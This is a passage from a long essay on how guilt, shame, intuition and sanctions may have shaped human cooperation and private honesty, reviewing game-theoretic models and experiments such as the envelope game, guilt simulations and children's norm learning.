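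Two kinds of agent can take over the population. Intuitive defectors always defect and never deliberate. Dual-process cooperators cooperate by default but defect if they deliberate and find that an encounter is one-shot. With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, selection favours the dual-process cooperators once *p* reaches about 0.3.

Deliberation saves a dual-process cooperator the cost *c* whenever an encounter turns out to be one-shot, so it is worth paying up to *c*(1 − *p*) for. With a cost of 1 and prices spread evenly from 0 to 1, this limit is also the share of encounters in which the agent deliberates:

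| Encounters with future consequences | Encounters in which the agent deliberates | One-shot encounters in which it cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |

The result in the bottom row is close to the claim that constant sanction made people good in private. When nearly every encounter has consequences, checking for an exception is seldom worth the effort, so the agent cooperates in nearly all the exceptions too. But it does so only because it has not stopped to think, and if deliberation took no effort, it would defect in every one-shot encounter.

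Deliberation cannot make this agent more cooperative, since it already cooperates by default. The opposite type of agent would defect by default and deliberate in order to cooperate where that is beneficial. It fails in Bear and Rand's model because its deliberation is useful only if its partner has deliberated too. Suppose *p* is 0.2. Mutual cooperation in an encounter with consequences is worth 3, so deliberating is worth 0.6 on average if the partner is sure to cooperate. But agents willing to give up at most 0.6 to deliberate do so only 60 per cent of the time, which reduces the value to 0.36. Agents willing to give up at most 0.36 deliberate even less often, and so on until nobody deliberates.

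In *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation*, Jagau and van Veelen (2017) showed that this conclusion depends on how the effort needed to deliberate is distributed. Suppose that it is nearly always close to 0.3. Agents willing to exert up to 0.6 then deliberate almost every time, so deliberating remains worth almost 0.6, and the type can persist. They call such agents dual-process defectors. In announcing a seminar on an earlier version, Jagau and van Veelen (2016) reported that hump-shaped distributions, like the normal distribution, can produce them. Clustering around a typical value seems at least as realistic as an even spread, so the theory gives no firm reason to expect that people's first impulses are the generous ones.

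Their seminar abstract also describes agents that wait to see whether an encounter continues, without deliberating or committing themselves. In another variant, agents can see whether others deliberate, so not deliberating can be an advantage.

Bear and colleagues also considered deliberation that is sometimes wrong, for instance 10 per cent of the time. An agent that mistakes an encounter with consequences for a one-shot encounter loses a benefit of 3. At that error rate, their formula implies that deliberation is not worthwhile, however little effort it takes, once more than three-quarters of encounters have consequences. The agents that evolve beyond that point cooperate in every encounter and never deliberate.

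They also let intuition pick up some information. If first impressions are right three times out of four, an agent can do well by cooperating when an encounter seems to have consequences and defecting when it seems to be one-shot. Deliberation can make this agent cooperate more, because it sometimes corrects a mistaken impression that an encounter is one-shot.

When consequences are common enough, though, selection favours agents that ignore the impression and cooperate anyway. At *p* = 0.5, an impression that an encounter is one-shot is wrong a quarter of the time. Defecting wrongly loses 3 and cooperating wrongly loses 1, so defecting and cooperating are equally good if the partner is sure to cooperate. When *p* is higher, it is better to ignore the impression. Agents then follow the simple rule because it is an advantage in itself, not because they are unable to notice their circumstances.

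Small groups might strengthen all this. In *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, Mosleh and Rand (2018) placed agents in networks where they met only their neighbours. With fewer neighbours, dual-process cooperators evolved at lower values of *p* and deliberated less, because cooperators tended to be surrounded by other cooperators. But agents in that simulation copied the strategies of successful neighbours.

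Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini (2024), in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, used the same set-up with agents that learned from their own payoffs to repeat whatever had worked. These agents also switched from intuitive defection to dual-process cooperation when *p* was high enough, but having few neighbours now made the switch harder. They would also give up about twice as much payoff to deliberate. Having few neighbours can therefore help or hinder intuitive cooperation, depending on how agents change their behaviour.

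### Do people cooperate more when they hurry?

In 2012 Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more to a common project if they had to decide quickly than if they had to wait. One would expect this of dual-process cooperators, and the finding prompted many further experiments.

In 2017 many laboratories repeated the time-pressure test in a preregistered study. Mosleh and Rand acknowledge that the results raised questions about whether time pressure affects cooperation in one-shot games. They object that 66 per cent of the participants who were supposed to decide quickly missed the time limit. They also cite a later preregistered study that solved this problem and found more cooperation under time pressure than after a delay. Rand is defending his own finding, but the missed time limits are a real problem with the 2017 study.

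Missed deadlines make such an experiment hard to interpret. If only a third of a group hurries, an effect of 9 percentage points among those who hurry will appear as an effect of about 3 points in the whole group. Leaving out the people who were late can bias the result, because those who answer quickly may already be more cooperative or may have understood the game differently.

Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. Besides time pressure, researchers encourage intuition with methods such as giving participants a second task to occupy their minds or asking them to trust their intuition. A summary by the Association for Psychological Science, also titled *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, reports that encouraging intuition significantly increased cooperation, but only in games where selfishness was always the best option. Rand found no sign that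 journals had favoured positive results. His *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (2019) covered 91 experiments. Since Rand also proposed the hypothesis, an independent analysis would carry more weight.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016), participants under extreme time pressure, or with their self-control already depleted, made more selfish choices. The researchers suggest that cooperation may be highest under light pressure, because people need a moment's thought to recognize that an unfamiliar game resembles a situation for which they already have a habit. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2021) found that people cooperated and punished less when they had to do a second task at the same time.

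In *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty*, Costa, Arantes and Keating (2022) found signs that intuition favoured cooperation, but only in the first 50 rounds of a long game. Participants cooperated less as the game went on, perhaps because they were learning which choices earned them more. If haste does make people more cooperative, the effect seems to depend heavily on the type of pressure, its strength and how well people know the game.

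A clear effect of haste would be hard to use as evidence of internalization. People who value fairness for its own sake should still be fair after thinking it over, so a fall in cooperation after a delay suggests that some people had been cooperating out of habit. But many people cooperate even when they have plenty of time. The Japanese students who returned a partner's cooperation could see what they were giving up, so a theory of hasty decisions cannot easily explain their choice.

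### Caution, haste and principle

One way to sort these models is by what each agent would do if it were certain that its choice would have no consequences and could think for as long as it liked without penalty. Researchers can put a similar question to language models that reason before choosing.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Person with Yudkowsky's inhibition | Still holds back |
| Delton and colleagues' agent with evolved motives | Usually cooperates |
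| Delton and colleagues' agent with evolved beliefs | Defects |
| Bear and Rand's dual-process cooperator | Defects |
| Jagau and van Veelen's dual-process defector | Defects |

The agent with evolved beliefs is a cautious calculator. It is generous because it might see a partner again, and proof that it won't would remove that reason. The dual-process cooperator also calculates, but hastily, and when it has time it looks for exceptions and takes advantage of them. Agents that cooperate everywhere and never check are harder to classify, because they wouldn't find out that nothing was at stake. They resemble the person in the wallet example who acts out of habit.

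Only Yudkowsky's inhibition and the evolved motive come close to internalization. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, compare generosity to sexual attraction, which evolved because it led to children, yet men are still attracted to women who use contraception. In the same way, selection could have favoured generosity because it led to profitable partnerships, while the generous person just wants to be generous. Even if an evolutionary explanation refers only to payoffs, it does not show that the person is calculating them.

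Even so, a motive to help a partner is narrower than a capacity to internalize norms. The agents in the simulations by Delton and colleagues and by Bear and Rand decide whether to give someone a benefit. They have no rules to learn, so the simulations explain little about why people feel guilty about breaking a food taboo or wearing the wrong clothes to a funeral. Yudkowsky's inhibition does cover such cases, because he supposed that the feeling was universal but that what it forbade varied from tribe to tribe. But he argued for it informally, and none of the simulations discussed here test it.

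Something must also stop selection from tuning either kind of principle more finely. A person who felt guilt only when there was a real chance of discovery would have the same protection and could still break norms when it was safe. Perhaps genes cannot build anything so precise, as Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson suggests. Or perhaps a conscience that switched off in safe conditions would be a disadvantage, if other people could tell who had one and preferred partners who did not calculate their chances of being caught.

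## Can guilt and a refusal to calculate earn trust?

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that people do prefer such partners, so a conscience can benefit the person who has it. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to open a second shop in another town, where she could never detect theft by the manager. If she hires an honest manager, each of them gains 2. If she hires a thief, he gains 3 and she loses 1. If she hires nobody, both get 0. She cannot deter theft with a threat, because she would never know when to carry it out. She therefore hires a manager only if she can tell that he would feel too guilty to steal.

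Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, describes guilt in Frank's theory as a commitment device, which holds people to a course that a dispassionate calculation would reject. Anger likewise holds people to revenge. Frank opened his book with the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two American families. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* points out that the killers defeated their own purposes, since their revenge led to revenge on them. But people may hesitate to attack a family that always retaliates.

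The New York Review of Books noted that the theory seems paradoxical because it implies that people do better for themselves when they are not trying to. Frank's answer resembles Krasnow and Delton's point about generosity. The honest manager benefits from his honesty, but he is not honest in order to benefit. If he were, he would start stealing as soon as he had the job.

### Telling the honest from the mimics

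A manager who seemed honest and stole anyway would do best. If selection can produce such mimics, they should replace honest people until signs of conscience no longer predict honesty and the shopkeeper stops hiring. This is the green-beard problem again, with mimics in place of mutants that have the beard but don't help.

Frank argues, according to the blog post *Passions within reason* (2015), that moral emotions are hard to fake and fairly easy to check. They are hard to fake partly because cheating usually brings an immediate gain, while any damage to a reputation comes later, and people tend to give too much weight to whatever is immediate. Someone who behaves well only to protect his reputation will therefore sometimes cheat. Guilt is also immediate, so it can outweigh the temptation, and a long clean record is some evidence that a person feels it.

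Checking takes effort, which limits how far honesty can spread. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, two honest players get 2 each, and an honest player who meets a cheat loses 1. Suppose honest people can be sure of finding an honest partner if they give up 0.3 to check. They then get 1.7 each. Without checking, they average 1.4 if 80 per cent of people are honest and 1.85 if 95 per cent are. Above 90 per cent, checking isn't worthwhile, so cheats find victims easily and start to increase. On this argument, some cheats should survive even if the test is perfectly reliable.

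Guilt is also hard to see. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, note that guilt, unlike some other emotions, has no typical facial expression or posture, though people do trust signs of it to some degree. If the shopkeeper can learn little from a candidate's face, she has to rely mostly on his past behavior, and she can only hear about what someone saw. A record of returning money in front of witnesses is weak evidence of what a man does alone. She would have less trouble if she could inspect his inner workings, as developers partly can with AI models.

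A researcher writing for Cambridge University Press complains that work on the evolution of cooperation largely missed Frank's idea, perhaps because prisoner's dilemmas are so simple to model. The researcher argues that modeling more of them will never solve the problem.

### The envelope game

In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) designed a different game, in which players can respond to how someone decides as well as to what she does. They start by observing that people are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper and wary of one who first asks how long it is.

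In each round, the first player receives an envelope that contains the size of the temptation to defect, which is low with probability *p* and high otherwise. She can open it or leave it closed, then cooperates or defects. The second player sees both choices and either leaves or stays. If he stays, there is another round with probability *w*. When she cooperates, she gets *a* and he gets *b*. When she defects, she gets *L* if the temptation is low and *H* if it is high, both more than *a*, and he loses *d*.

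Let *a* = 1, *L* = 2, *H* = 10, *p* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.8, so that a relationship lasts five rounds on average if nobody ends it. The first player's expected totals are:

| First player | Partner leaves if she looks | Partner leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Looks, then always cooperates | 1 | 5 |
| Looks, then cooperates only if the temptation is low | 2.8 | 7.8 |
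| Always defects | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If her partner doesn't mind her looking, her best plan is to cooperate while the temptation is low and take the 10 when it is offered. With *b* = 1 and *d* = 5, he loses 0.56 on average over the relationship, even though she cooperates in four rounds out of five. If he leaves as soon as she looks, her best plan is to keep the envelope closed and cooperate, and they each get 5.

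In general, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, when

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H*

The left side is the value of a lasting relationship, here 5, and the right side is the average temptation, here 3.6. The average matters because a player who looked would lose her partner anyway, so she would do best to defect whatever she found. Looking and still always cooperating is an equilibrium only if *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *H*. This condition is stricter because she must resist even the largest temptation knowing its size, and it fails here because *H* is 10. Cooperating without looking also requires that defection hurt the second player so much that he would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low. That holds if *pb* is less than (1 − *p*)*d*, as it is here (0.8 against 1).

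With these payoffs, her refusal to look matters only when *w* is at least 0.72 but below 0.9. Below 0.72, the relationship is worth less than the average temptation. Once *w* reaches 0.9, the relationship is worth at least 10, so a player who looks will cooperate too, and her partner has no reason to care how she decides. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who would always lose more by ending a valuable partnership than he could gain by cheating, so nobody needs to worry if he is strategic. This fits badly with the idea that people became principled because sanctions were constant, because people who calculated would have made good partners if sanctions had always outweighed the gains from cheating.

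If nobody ever looks, a second player who tolerates looking does just as well as one who objects to it, so objecting could disappear by chance. In the example, looking is worthwhile unless at least 56 per cent of second players object. But an occasional first player who looks is enough to make objecting worthwhile, because a second player who leaves her after the first round loses 0.2 on average, while one who waits for her to defect loses 0.56.

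Hoffman and colleagues simulated how both sides' strategies would evolve from 10,000 random starting points for each of 50 values of *a*. Some populations settled on cooperation without looking. In others, first players always defected and second players mostly left at once, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. A refusal to calculate can therefore last once partners reward it, but it is not guaranteed to start.

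### Not checking for witnesses

The game can explain honesty in private only if the envelope contains something other than the size of the temptation. Hoffman and colleagues also describe a version in which a player who looks learns how likely the relationship is to continue. They suggest that people learned or evolved not to consider who is watching, so that others can count on them when nobody is. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) adapted the idea to players who meet only once.

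The theory assumes that nobody can look in secret. This is reasonable in company, because people who deliberate take longer to respond, their pupils widen, their hearts beat faster, and they may ask revealing questions. It is much less reasonable for a hunter alone with a carcass, who can look around for witnesses unseen. The model explains why he would not weigh up a theft when his partners are present, but it explains his honesty when he is alone only if the habit of not looking is too general to switch off.

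Frank's theory assumes instead that a feeling people can see today will still bind the person tomorrow. He applied it to love, which keeps couples together through illness and poverty. Critics objected that people could have evolved to be in love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues consider their own assumption more realistic but accept that the existing evidence fits both theories. Nobody has yet shown that people cannot display love while keeping track of what they give up for the relationship.

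### Do people calculate less when others can see?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested the theory with two economic games in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. In one, participants chose whether to find out how much they would lose by helping. In the other, the researchers timed how long participants took to decide whether to help. People were less likely to calculate when others could see how they made the decision. Those who helped without calculating were also trusted more, and they proved more trustworthy.

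However, an attempt to repeat this work failed. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one result from each of 26 papers. They picked 24 papers based on how social scientists had bet on the outcome and two at random, one of which was the paper by Jordan and colleagues. The new experiment had 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original, and FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in a database of replications, records it as a failure. Across the project, 14 of the 26 results held up. The failed replication makes the paper considerably weaker support for the envelope game, though it does not refute everything else in the paper.

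Hoffman and colleagues cite other findings that fit their theory. Participants who read about people returning lost wallets thought better of those who did so without hesitating. In another experiment, people cooperated more with someone who had helped a third person while believing that nobody could return the favour. Observers also seem to judge a person more harshly the longer she considers breaking a taboo, such as the one against selling a child, even if she refuses in the end. These studies show whom observers admire, but not whether those people behave well in private.

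The finding by Jordan and colleagues, if true, even counts against that. People who calculate less when watched presumably calculate more when alone, so their refusal to calculate looks more like a display of principle than a real commitment to it.

In *Commitment and impersonation*, Manvir Singh and Moshe Hoffman describe two types of people who gain trust by appearing principled. Committed agents have an extreme psychology that never lets them depart from a maxim, and others trust them for it. Impersonators unknowingly pass for committed agents to gain the same trust. Since observers can judge only by behaviour, impersonators have to ignore trade-offs and compromises too. Asking people about their motives will not reveal the difference, because impersonators sincerely believe that they are principled. A large temptation with a negligible risk of discovery might reveal it, since an impersonator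 has nothing to gain from resisting.

### Guilt that leads to restraint or apology

Frank's honest manager benefits because others recognise his guilt in advance. *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, in Emotion Researcher, summarises the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's work on other ways guilt could benefit the person who feels it. Guilt can stop people from provoking retaliation or punishment. It can also keep them committed to a joint project, as in the stag hunt. In this game, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to chase a hare. If half a stag is better than a hare, a hunter who stays because he would feel guilty about leaving does better than one who leaves, as long as his partner stays too.

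Restraint that only avoids punishment adds little to prudence, since someone who calculates well would avoid the same punishments. Rosenstock and O'Connor concede that an organism does not need guilt to behave this way, but they argue that because guilt did evolve, it is worth knowing where it would have been an advantage.

Their own model concerns apology. Players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the other gets 0. In the main simulations, a relationship lasts 20 rounds on average, and players accidentally do the opposite of what they intended once in every hundred rounds. These accidents are disastrous for "grim triggers", who stop cooperating for good once a partner defects. Guilt-prone players behave like grim triggers, except that they apologise after a slip, which lowers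 their own payoff, and forgive partners who do the same.

Fakers defect every time and then apologise. If their victims always believed them, they would get 3 a round minus what they lose by apologising, compared with about 2 a round for a pair of guilt-prone players. Faking therefore stops being worthwhile when each apology loses them more than 1. A guilt-prone player apologises about once in a hundred rounds, so she would lose only about 0.01 a round. The forum post *Guilt* gives the example of a lawyer who whips himself in public to show remorse. A dishonest rival could copy him, but if she had to whip herself after every swindle, she would do better to stop swindling.

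Apologies can require a smaller sacrifice if victims sometimes see through fake ones. Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations for each setting. When fakers succeeded 95 per cent of the time, guilt was most likely to evolve if apologizing lowered the apologizer's payoff by 0.4. When they succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the best reduction was 0.2. When they succeeded less often than that, any reduction made guilt less likely to evolve, because it burdened the guilty and did little to deter anyone else. Guilt also evolved more easily when relationships were long.

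Guilt-prone players also need partners who forgive. An apology achieves nothing with grim trigger players, who never forgive a defection. A population of grim trigger players or of defectors can keep out a few guilt-prone newcomers. The model combines apologising and forgiving in a single strategy, and Rosenstock and O'Connor admit that they do not explain how the two became linked.

Partners may also care whether the remorse is real. The biologist Robert Trivers, whom Hoffman and colleagues quote, argued in 1971 that people should distrust someone who makes amends out of calculation, since he may also calculate that he should cheat when detection is less likely. But in the apology model, the victim always knows about the offence. The model may explain why people feel bad enough to repair a relationship after they are caught. Someone whose offence nobody has noticed does not need forgiveness,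 and would need it only if she confessed.

### Guilt that depends on the other person

Other studies distinguish guilt that depends on a partner's feelings from guilt that does not. In 2017 the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and colleagues found that only the first kind could evolve. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023), Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han put both kinds into the same population and asked whether that finding still held when agents met only their neighbours.

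Pairs of agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Guilt-prone agents defect in the first round, lose some payoff to guilt, and can then switch to cooperating. Agents with non-social guilt do this whatever their partner feels. Agents with social guilt feel guilty only if their partner also feels guilty about defecting, and they may have to give up some payoff to find out. Suppose an agent gives up 1 to bring its partner 2, guilt costs 2, and reading a partner's feelings is free. The totals over ten rounds for an agent that switches after feeling guilty, and for one that never feels guilt, are:

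| | Against its own type | Against a guiltless defector |
|---|---|---|
| Social guilt | 7 | 0 |
| Non-social guilt | 7 | −11 |
| Guiltless defector | 0 | 0 |

The guiltless defector gets 18 from a partner with non-social guilt. When any agent can meet any other, such defectors eliminate non-social guilt, but social guilt can spread if the payoff lost to reading others is small enough. Guilt also has to lower an agent's payoff by the right amount. If the loss is smaller than the loss from cooperating, agents do better to keep defecting and feel guilty. If the loss is more than 9 in this example, it cancels everything a pair gains from nine rounds of cooperation. Social guilt was most common in the simulations when guilt lowered payoffs by about as much as cooperating did.

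Guilt did better when agents interacted only with neighbours and copied the successful ones. On a grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, social guilt dominated when feeling guilty reduced an agent's payoff by about 1 to 8, as long as reading others reduced it only a little. Some non-social guilt survived when reading others reduced payoffs more. Non-social guilt became common in networks of 1,000 agents with a few highly connected members, if cooperating gave the partner 4 instead of 2. Guilt-prone agents formed clusters, which protected them from defectors. The journal version, *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025), reports the same pattern.

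Social guilt in this model is close to reciprocity, because an agent that minds cheating only when its victim would mind cheating too is not following a norm for its own sake. Non-social guilt is closer to a private conscience, and it needs neighbours who won't exploit it. Small camps might have provided them. But in the network models of intuitive cooperation, the effect of having few neighbours reversed when agents learned from their own payoffs instead of copying others. Nobody has shown that non-social guilt would survive that change in how agents learn.

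### Shame

In *A Cooperative Species* (2011), the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis compare shame to pain, because both steer people away from harmful acts without requiring them to work out the consequences. They argue that shame amplifies punishment. Someone who gains 1 by free riding and loses 0.5 when others punish him will keep free riding. If each unit of punishment also brings 1.5 units of shame, he loses 1.25 in total, which is more than he gains, so he stops. Punishers can then use mockery where they might otherwise need violence, which makes punishing less risky for them.

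In material terms, though, a shameless man accepts the loss of 0.5 and still comes out 0.5 ahead. Shame benefits the person who feels it only if sanctions get worse for people who ignore them. Sanctions did get worse for the two Ju/'hoansi boasters, who could have avoided the harsher treatment by feeling ashamed at the first joke. Where sanctions do not escalate, a person's shame mainly benefits the other members of the group, so shame would spread only through something like competition between groups.

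People's shame also seems to match their audience's judgment closely. Sznycer and colleagues had found strong correlations in the United States, India and Israel, and *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame* (2018) extended the finding to 899 people in 15 small-scale communities around the world. The shame people expected to feel about an act closely followed how harshly others in their community would judge someone for it, with an average correlation of 0.84. The acts were imagined, but such similar results in such distant places would be hard to explain by cultural contact. The team argues that shame lets a person weigh the social damage an act would do against its direct benefit. If so, shame is useful to someone who calculates, because it helps him estimate that damage and he can still decide that the act is worth it.

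Experiments suggest that guilt depends less on an audience than shame does. Regner (2021), in *What's Behind Image?*, varied a game in which players could give money away. In the basic version, a disposition to guilt explained how much people gave. When a third person learned of the choice and could identify the giver, people disposed to shame gave more. But when players had an excuse for being selfish, a disposition to guilt no longer explained their giving.

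People also escape guilt by staying ignorant. In *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 7,978 participants, who were more generous when they received information about the consequences of their choices than when they could avoid it. People prone to guilt responded more strongly to the information. Many participants preferred not to look at the harm they might do, whereas trustworthy players in the envelope game avoid looking at what they could gain.

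Being watched by strangers made almost no difference to generosity in that experiment. This supports the view that guilt can work without an audience, but Molho (2025) cautions that observers who can track someone's reputation and act on it later might have a much stronger effect.

### Which emotion would constant sanction produce?

Wrongdoing itself triggers guilt, while the prospect of disapproval triggers shame. If others had discovered every offence, both feelings would have restrained people on the same occasions, and selection would hardly have favoured one over the other. If even a few offences would go undiscovered, shame has the material advantage, because it leaves people free to benefit from them. Nearly constant sanction should therefore have produced strong shame and a good sense of what other people condemn. Guilt about secret acts could have survived too if the opportunities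 people missed because of it were rare or small, but it would have needed some other benefit to spread.

Frequent discovery could have favoured one part of guilt, the urge to make amends. Cimpeanu and colleagues note that shame tends to make people hide instead. Under a surcharge for concealment like the Mentawai one, a thief might pay a fine of 2 if he confessed and 3 if others exposed him. Confessing would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure was above two-thirds, so guilt would have been more useful than shame in a camp where hiding seldom worked. This reasoning does not extend to offences likely to stay secret.

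Many of these models are too abstract to identify a specific emotion. The philosopher Kurth argues, for example, that Grant Ramsey and Michael Deem's account, which traces guilt to empathy, does not distinguish guilt from shame well enough to show which one it explains. The same is true of a simulation in which agents lose some payoff after defecting and then start to cooperate. The programmers call the loss guilt, but shame could have the same effect if a partner had seen the defection.

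Frank's argument is the exception, because it depends on acts that nobody can detect. The shopkeeper needs an honest manager only because she can't catch a thief. If she could, she might hire a manager who calculates whether stealing is worth the risk, and count the takings. Guilt that restrains people in private would have benefited them most where they knew one another well enough to judge character but still had to trust one another out of sight. The Ju/'hoansi camps roughly fit that description, since people there talked constantly, kept lasting exchange partnerships and had secret supplies of tea and sugar. On this account, private guilt arose as much from the gaps in sanction as from sanction itself, and it could have spread only if people were good at telling who had it.

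## Do norms learned under sanction outlast it within one lifetime?

Frank's honest manager already has a conscience when the shopkeeper meets him. Someone must have taught him that stealing from an employer is wrong, probably with scolding and praise. Whether the lesson lasts once the scolding and praise stop depends on what he learned from it. How much of norm psychology is inherited partly determines whether a community could go on producing people like him.

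### How much of norm psychology is inherited?

Chudek and Henrich (2011), in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, argue that people inherit mental mechanisms specifically for norms. Once early humans depended on know-how too complex for one person to invent, they did better if they copied others and matched their neighbours, for instance by using the same gesture for a viper. Selection then favoured people who noticed common practices and became motivated to follow them. They think that once groups enforced these practices, selection also favoured internalization because it helps people resist short-term temptation and avoid mistakes in weighing costs and benefits. Yudkowsky proposed a similar advantage to avoiding such mistakes.

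Their best evidence comes from young children, who can infer a rule after seeing an action once and then object when someone else does it differently. Children also copy useless steps in an adult's demonstration, even when they are able to leave them out, whereas chimpanzees skip them. Copying everything makes sense for a learner who will meet many arbitrary rules and can't tell in advance which ones matter.

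Heyes accepts most of these observations but denies that they show an inherited mechanism for norms. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that an ability is probably innate if children develop it before their surroundings have given them enough information to learn it. Heyes considers this a sound test but thinks supporters of an inherited norm psychology have not applied it. A three-year-old who tells a puppet "No, it does not go like this!" has spent three years among people who correct one another, and adults also reveal their attitudes unintentionally through emotional reactions and casual remarks. Norms could also be universal and important without an inherited mechanism. Societies with similar problems could have arrived at similar solutions, and reading is important even though it is too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for it.

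She also cites evidence that people confuse descriptive norms with injunctive ones. In one experiment, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, saying things such as "that's not allowed". If people inherited a mechanism for detecting what a group requires, they should not so easily mistake what is common for what is required. Defenders of such a mechanism could reply that the two usually coincided in ancestral groups, but Heyes objects that this is only an excuse unless someone shows when the mistake would have been useful.

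Both sides cite brain studies. Chudek and Henrich report that cooperating and punishing in line with local norms activate the same reward circuits as receiving cash, which they take as a sign that people have internalized the norms. Heyes reports that people learn what a group prefers through the same dopamine-dependent process by which they learn which of two boxes earns more points, and concludes that general-purpose learning is at work. These conclusions are compatible, since someone can value a norm for its own sake even if the brain learned to value it the same way it learns to value food.

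In Heyes's account, small children comply because compliance brings hugs and smiles, and they learn this in much the same way that other animals learn what brings food. Adults and other children then talk to them about what is allowed, required and forbidden. Over years of such talk, children build the ability to reason about rules, which Heyes calls a cognitive gadget. She thinks people also learn guilt, shame and other emotions that motivate compliance from others. If she is right, the evolutionary models of guilt describe something that cultures, not genes, may have built.

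*Neither Human Normativity nor Human Groupness Are in Humanity's Genes* (Kish Bar-On and Lamm, 2023) extends the argument from norms to people's attachment to groups. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2022), Heyes describes her commentators' responses as constructive criticism and elaboration. But theorists cannot settle the question by argument. Heyes proposes testing whether children's grasp of norms varies with their opportunities to learn about them, and she notes that researchers on norms have made little use of differences between individuals in the same society.

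The dispute matters most for predicting what would happen after a long period without sanctions. If people inherit a norm psychology, children born at the end of that period would still be ready to absorb whatever norms adults began to teach. If the capacity is a cognitive gadget, a generation that grew up without correction or talk about rules might lack part of it and struggle to pass it on. Heyes therefore thinks parents, teachers and politicians have more responsibility for sustaining norms than the rival view implies. The dispute matters much less for adults, because once the capacity has fully developed, they have it whether it was inherited or learned.

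### When do children follow norms at their own expense?

*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020), the study of eight societies mentioned earlier, also tested why children's choices moved towards those of the adults around them. It found that adults' generosity depended on what others in their society considered correct. Participants saw one video describing the generous option as "right and good to choose" and another describing the selfish option the same way (ASU News, *Choose the generous reward*, 2019). Adults were more likely to be generous in communities where most people picked the video favouring generosity as the more correct.

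According to a University of York summary, children under seven mostly kept both rewards. Between the ages of 8 and 12, children in some societies increasingly gave one away, as the adults around them did. At about the same age, children in all eight societies began to respond more strongly to being told what was right. They shared more when they heard that generosity was right and less when they heard that selfishness was. This suggests they were becoming more responsive to norms in general, not just kinder.

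Related studies found changes at similar ages. House and Tomasello (2018), in *Modeling social norms increasingly influences costly sharing in middle childhood*, found that such statements began to affect how much German children shared between the ages of 6 and 11. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) covers 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. The children began to punish selfishness towards others in middle childhood, and this developed similarly in all six societies.

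Children object to other people's mistakes at three but don't reliably make sacrifices for a norm until about eight. House and colleagues attribute this shared timetable to a universal norm psychology. But Heyes expects explicit thinking about rules to become more influential in middle childhood, and by then children in all these societies have heard years of talk about right and wrong, so the timetable fits both accounts. It also doesn't show that eight-year-olds have internalized the norm, because a child may share to please the adult who called sharing right.

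### Imposing sanctions and then removing them

Experimenters cannot raise children without sanctions, but they can put adults under temporary rules and see what happens afterwards. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, had 96 people at Harvard play prisoner's dilemmas under one of two sets of rules. In both, two cooperators got 4 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a cooperator who met a defector got nothing. The rules differed in what a defector gained from a cooperator and in how long relationships lasted:

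| | Long relationships | Short relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another round | 7 in 8 | 1 in 8 |
| Points for defecting against a cooperator | 5 | 6 |
| Immediate gain from defecting | 1 | 2 |
| Expected later loss if the partner never cooperates again | 21 | 0.43 |

People mostly learned to cooperate under the first set of rules and to defect under the second. After about 50 rounds, everyone played several one-shot games with anonymous partners. In one of them, the dictator game, a player divides 100 points with someone who has no say. People who had played under the long-relationship rules gave away 22.7 per cent, and the others gave 9.5 per cent. The two groups began with different amounts of money so that unequal earnings would not explain the gap.

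The result also appeared among 237 Americans recruited online. Their gifts were 27.4 per cent after long relationships and 16.5 per cent after short ones, even though the recipients had not taken part in the earlier games. Neither experiment included people who went straight to the dictator game, so the gap could mean that long relationships made people more generous, that short ones made them meaner, or both. The Harvard experiment also assigned the rules by session, with three sessions for each set, so one unusual session could have had a large effect.

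In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017) used fines instead. They had 516 Americans play ten rounds of a public goods game online in groups of three. In some groups, a central authority had a 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent chance of inspecting each player, and it fined anyone it inspected 1.5 points for every point they had kept. Other groups had no inspections.

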